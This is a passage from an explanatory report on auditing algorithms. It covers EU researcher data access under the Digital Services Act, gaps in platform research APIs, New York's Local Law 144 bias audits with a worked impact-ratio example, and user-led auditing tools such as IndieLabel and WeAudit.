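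They also have to show that the data they request is necessary and proportionate. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that this is difficult because researchers may not know enough about a platform's data to specify what they need. The 2025 rules require platforms to provide inventories of their data but do not specify which categories they must make available. Because chatbot memories are private, a researcher who wanted to study them without donated exports would depend on this route.

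### Applying for data

The fullest account of how a platform handled applications for data access is in the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X 120 million euros. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a redacted copy the following January. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision's contents.

For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on them, all part-time. They might ask for more information about one point, then reject the application because of another. X gave applicants two weeks to reply but sometimes took more than a month to respond. Anyone could buy equivalent data for at least $5,000 a month.

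X also read the eligibility rules very narrowly. Marsh and Seiling imagine an American researcher who wants to study organised manipulation by collecting posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was not based in the EU, that the project concerned bad actors rather than X's own systems, and that some posts had nothing to do with Europe. The Commission rejected all three objections. It also decided that researchers seeking public data need no institutional affiliation, and that X may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts automatically without using X's own data service).

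Even a fair application process favours researchers who already have funding. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help required to apply for the data.

The Commission has also opened cases on researcher access against Meta and TikTok, and only the one against X has led to a fine.

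| Company | Finding on researcher access | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| X | Breach, December 2025; 40 million euros of the fine | Commission accepted a corrective plan in July 2026; X's appeal against the fine continues |
| Meta | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 | Unresolved on 30 November 2026 |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 | A settlement in December 2025 covered advertising, not researcher access |

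X has promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) states that X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, and the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X filed its appeal in February, and BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that the agreement does not stop the appeal.

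Meta reached a settlement on 30 November over how users report illegal posts and challenge decisions about their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, notes that the findings on researcher access remain open. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), said other investigations had not led to similar agreements because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments.

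Regulators also meet resistance when they demand data for themselves. In *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (2026), Stanciuc reports that all three companies are contesting requests from Ofcom, the British regulator. X called the requests the most burdensome it had received from any regulator.

### What approved researchers can see

Getting approval does not guarantee useful data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared what two test accounts saw with what the official research services, Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API, returned when searched for each post. One account scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 American election, and the other through TikTok's main feed before the 2025 German election. Together they collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours.

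About half of the Instagram posts (49.35%) were missing because Meta excluded accounts with too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some had already reached millions of people. Stories and live streams never appear because they vanish after a day and the services can take up to four days to add new content.

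The posts that remained came with less information. TikTok sends 186 pieces of data about a video to a user's browser and gives researchers 32 of them. For an Instagram post, the figures are 236 and 100. Much of the withheld data concerns the companies' own decisions, such as moderators' labels and flags for posts the platform has pushed down the ranking. Researchers would need this data to check whether a feed's stated reasons are true.

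The percentages come from only two accounts, both set up to follow politics, so they may not apply to other feeds. Meta's library also uses its own identifiers, so the researchers had to match some Instagram posts by hand. Both companies have since revised their definitions of public data several times. The size of the bias is less clear than its direction: the posts least likely to reach researchers are those a platform removed, demoted or showed only briefly, which matter most for studying harm.

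Bekavac and Mayer could measure these gaps only because they had collected the feeds independently, so X's promise on scraping is more valuable than it sounds, provided that X does not block the collectors by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri suggest that the audit of X's plan should also compare what users see with what researchers receive. Checking only that an application form exists would tell an auditor very little.

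### Local Law 144 in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to screen job candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

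The ratio can also mislead when an audit pools different jobs. In this invented example, a tool screens candidates for two of them.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 135 of 400 (33.8%) | 1.23 |

Women do worse in each job but better overall, because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An audit of the pooled figures would report men as the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.81. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list impact ratios and data reliability among the critical problems they met while building a tool for these audits. Their company sells auditing services, so it has an interest in more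 demanding rules, but that does not affect the calculation here.

Few audits have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 in the first six months. In a study reported in 2024 by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool does not count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies.

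In a December 2025 review of enforcement, the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible had also missed possible violations. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

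Relying on complaints was a mistake because rejected candidates, like the bank's applicants, see only their own rejection. Without knowing the other candidates' results, or even that software was involved, they have little basis for a complaint.

### Audits by users

In 2021 Hong Shen and colleagues described "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users notice something odd, tell others, and test their guesses together until, in some cases, the company responds. On Booking.com, for example, some guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category noticed that the site had turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Each of them could have discovered this alone, but only by knowing what marks they had entered.

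In 2020 Twitter users suspected that the automatic cropping of photo previews preferred white faces. Many of them tested this by posting tall images with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, swapping the positions, changing the backgrounds and comparing the crops. Twitter then ran its own tests and found differences from equal treatment of 4 percentage points in favour of white people and 8 in favour of women. It largely gave up automatic cropping. The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was smaller than the most widely shared examples implied. Evidence that spreads because it is striking often overstates the problem in this way.

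Researchers have built tools to make such audits more systematic. IndieLabel, which Michelle Lam and colleagues presented in 2022, lets one person audit a system that scores online comments for toxicity:

1. The person rates a small set of comments.
2. A model uses these ratings, and those of other people with similar views, to predict how the person would rate thousands more.
3. IndieLabel shows where the predictions and the system's scores differ most.
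4. The person examines those comments, groups them by theme and writes a report.

Seventeen people without technical training used an auditing tool on Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter. They found problems that experts had already identified and some that had received little attention. For example, the filter missed veiled insults that reinforce a stigma, and it penalised slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Recognising either problem takes knowledge that an outside expert may lack. The tool's weak point is that it predicts what each person thinks, so an apparent disagreement with the filter may be a prediction error. Participants could guard against this by reading the actual comments.

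WeAudit, by Wesley Deng and colleagues, is a tool for auditing image generators. Users enter two prompts that differ in one respect, compare the resulting images side by side, and report anything they consider harmful. They can also read and discuss other people's reports. In a three-week study, the tool helped people notice and think through possible harms, and professionals who build such systems said in interviews that they could act on the reports. This kind of audit requires no special access because users query the product as any customer would. Like other audits that rely on queries, it cannot show why a generator draws most of its nurses as women.

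### Expert access and the person affected

A competent audit by experts could protect millions of users who would never ask for an explanation, and a company can show an auditor trade secrets that it would not publish. But companies may still need to explain their systems to users.

An audit examines a system's general behaviour, so it can miss errors that affect individuals. Suppose a bank's records wrongly show a late payment for 100 of its 10,000 applicants, spread evenly across men and women. An auditor who compared the two groups would find no difference, and 99% of applicants would be unaffected. Each of the 100 people could spot the mistake at once if the bank told them about the recorded late payment, but nobody else is likely to know that it never happened. An annual audit would also come too late for someone who needs a loan this month.

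Individuals therefore still need explanations, and experts are more useful for checking that those explanations are true. The bank that refused an applicant for using 80% of their credit told them that 67.5% would have been enough. The applicant cannot test this without changing their finances and applying again. An auditor with only query access can resubmit the application with that one figure changed, do the same for a few hundred others, and count how often the system gives the promised approval.
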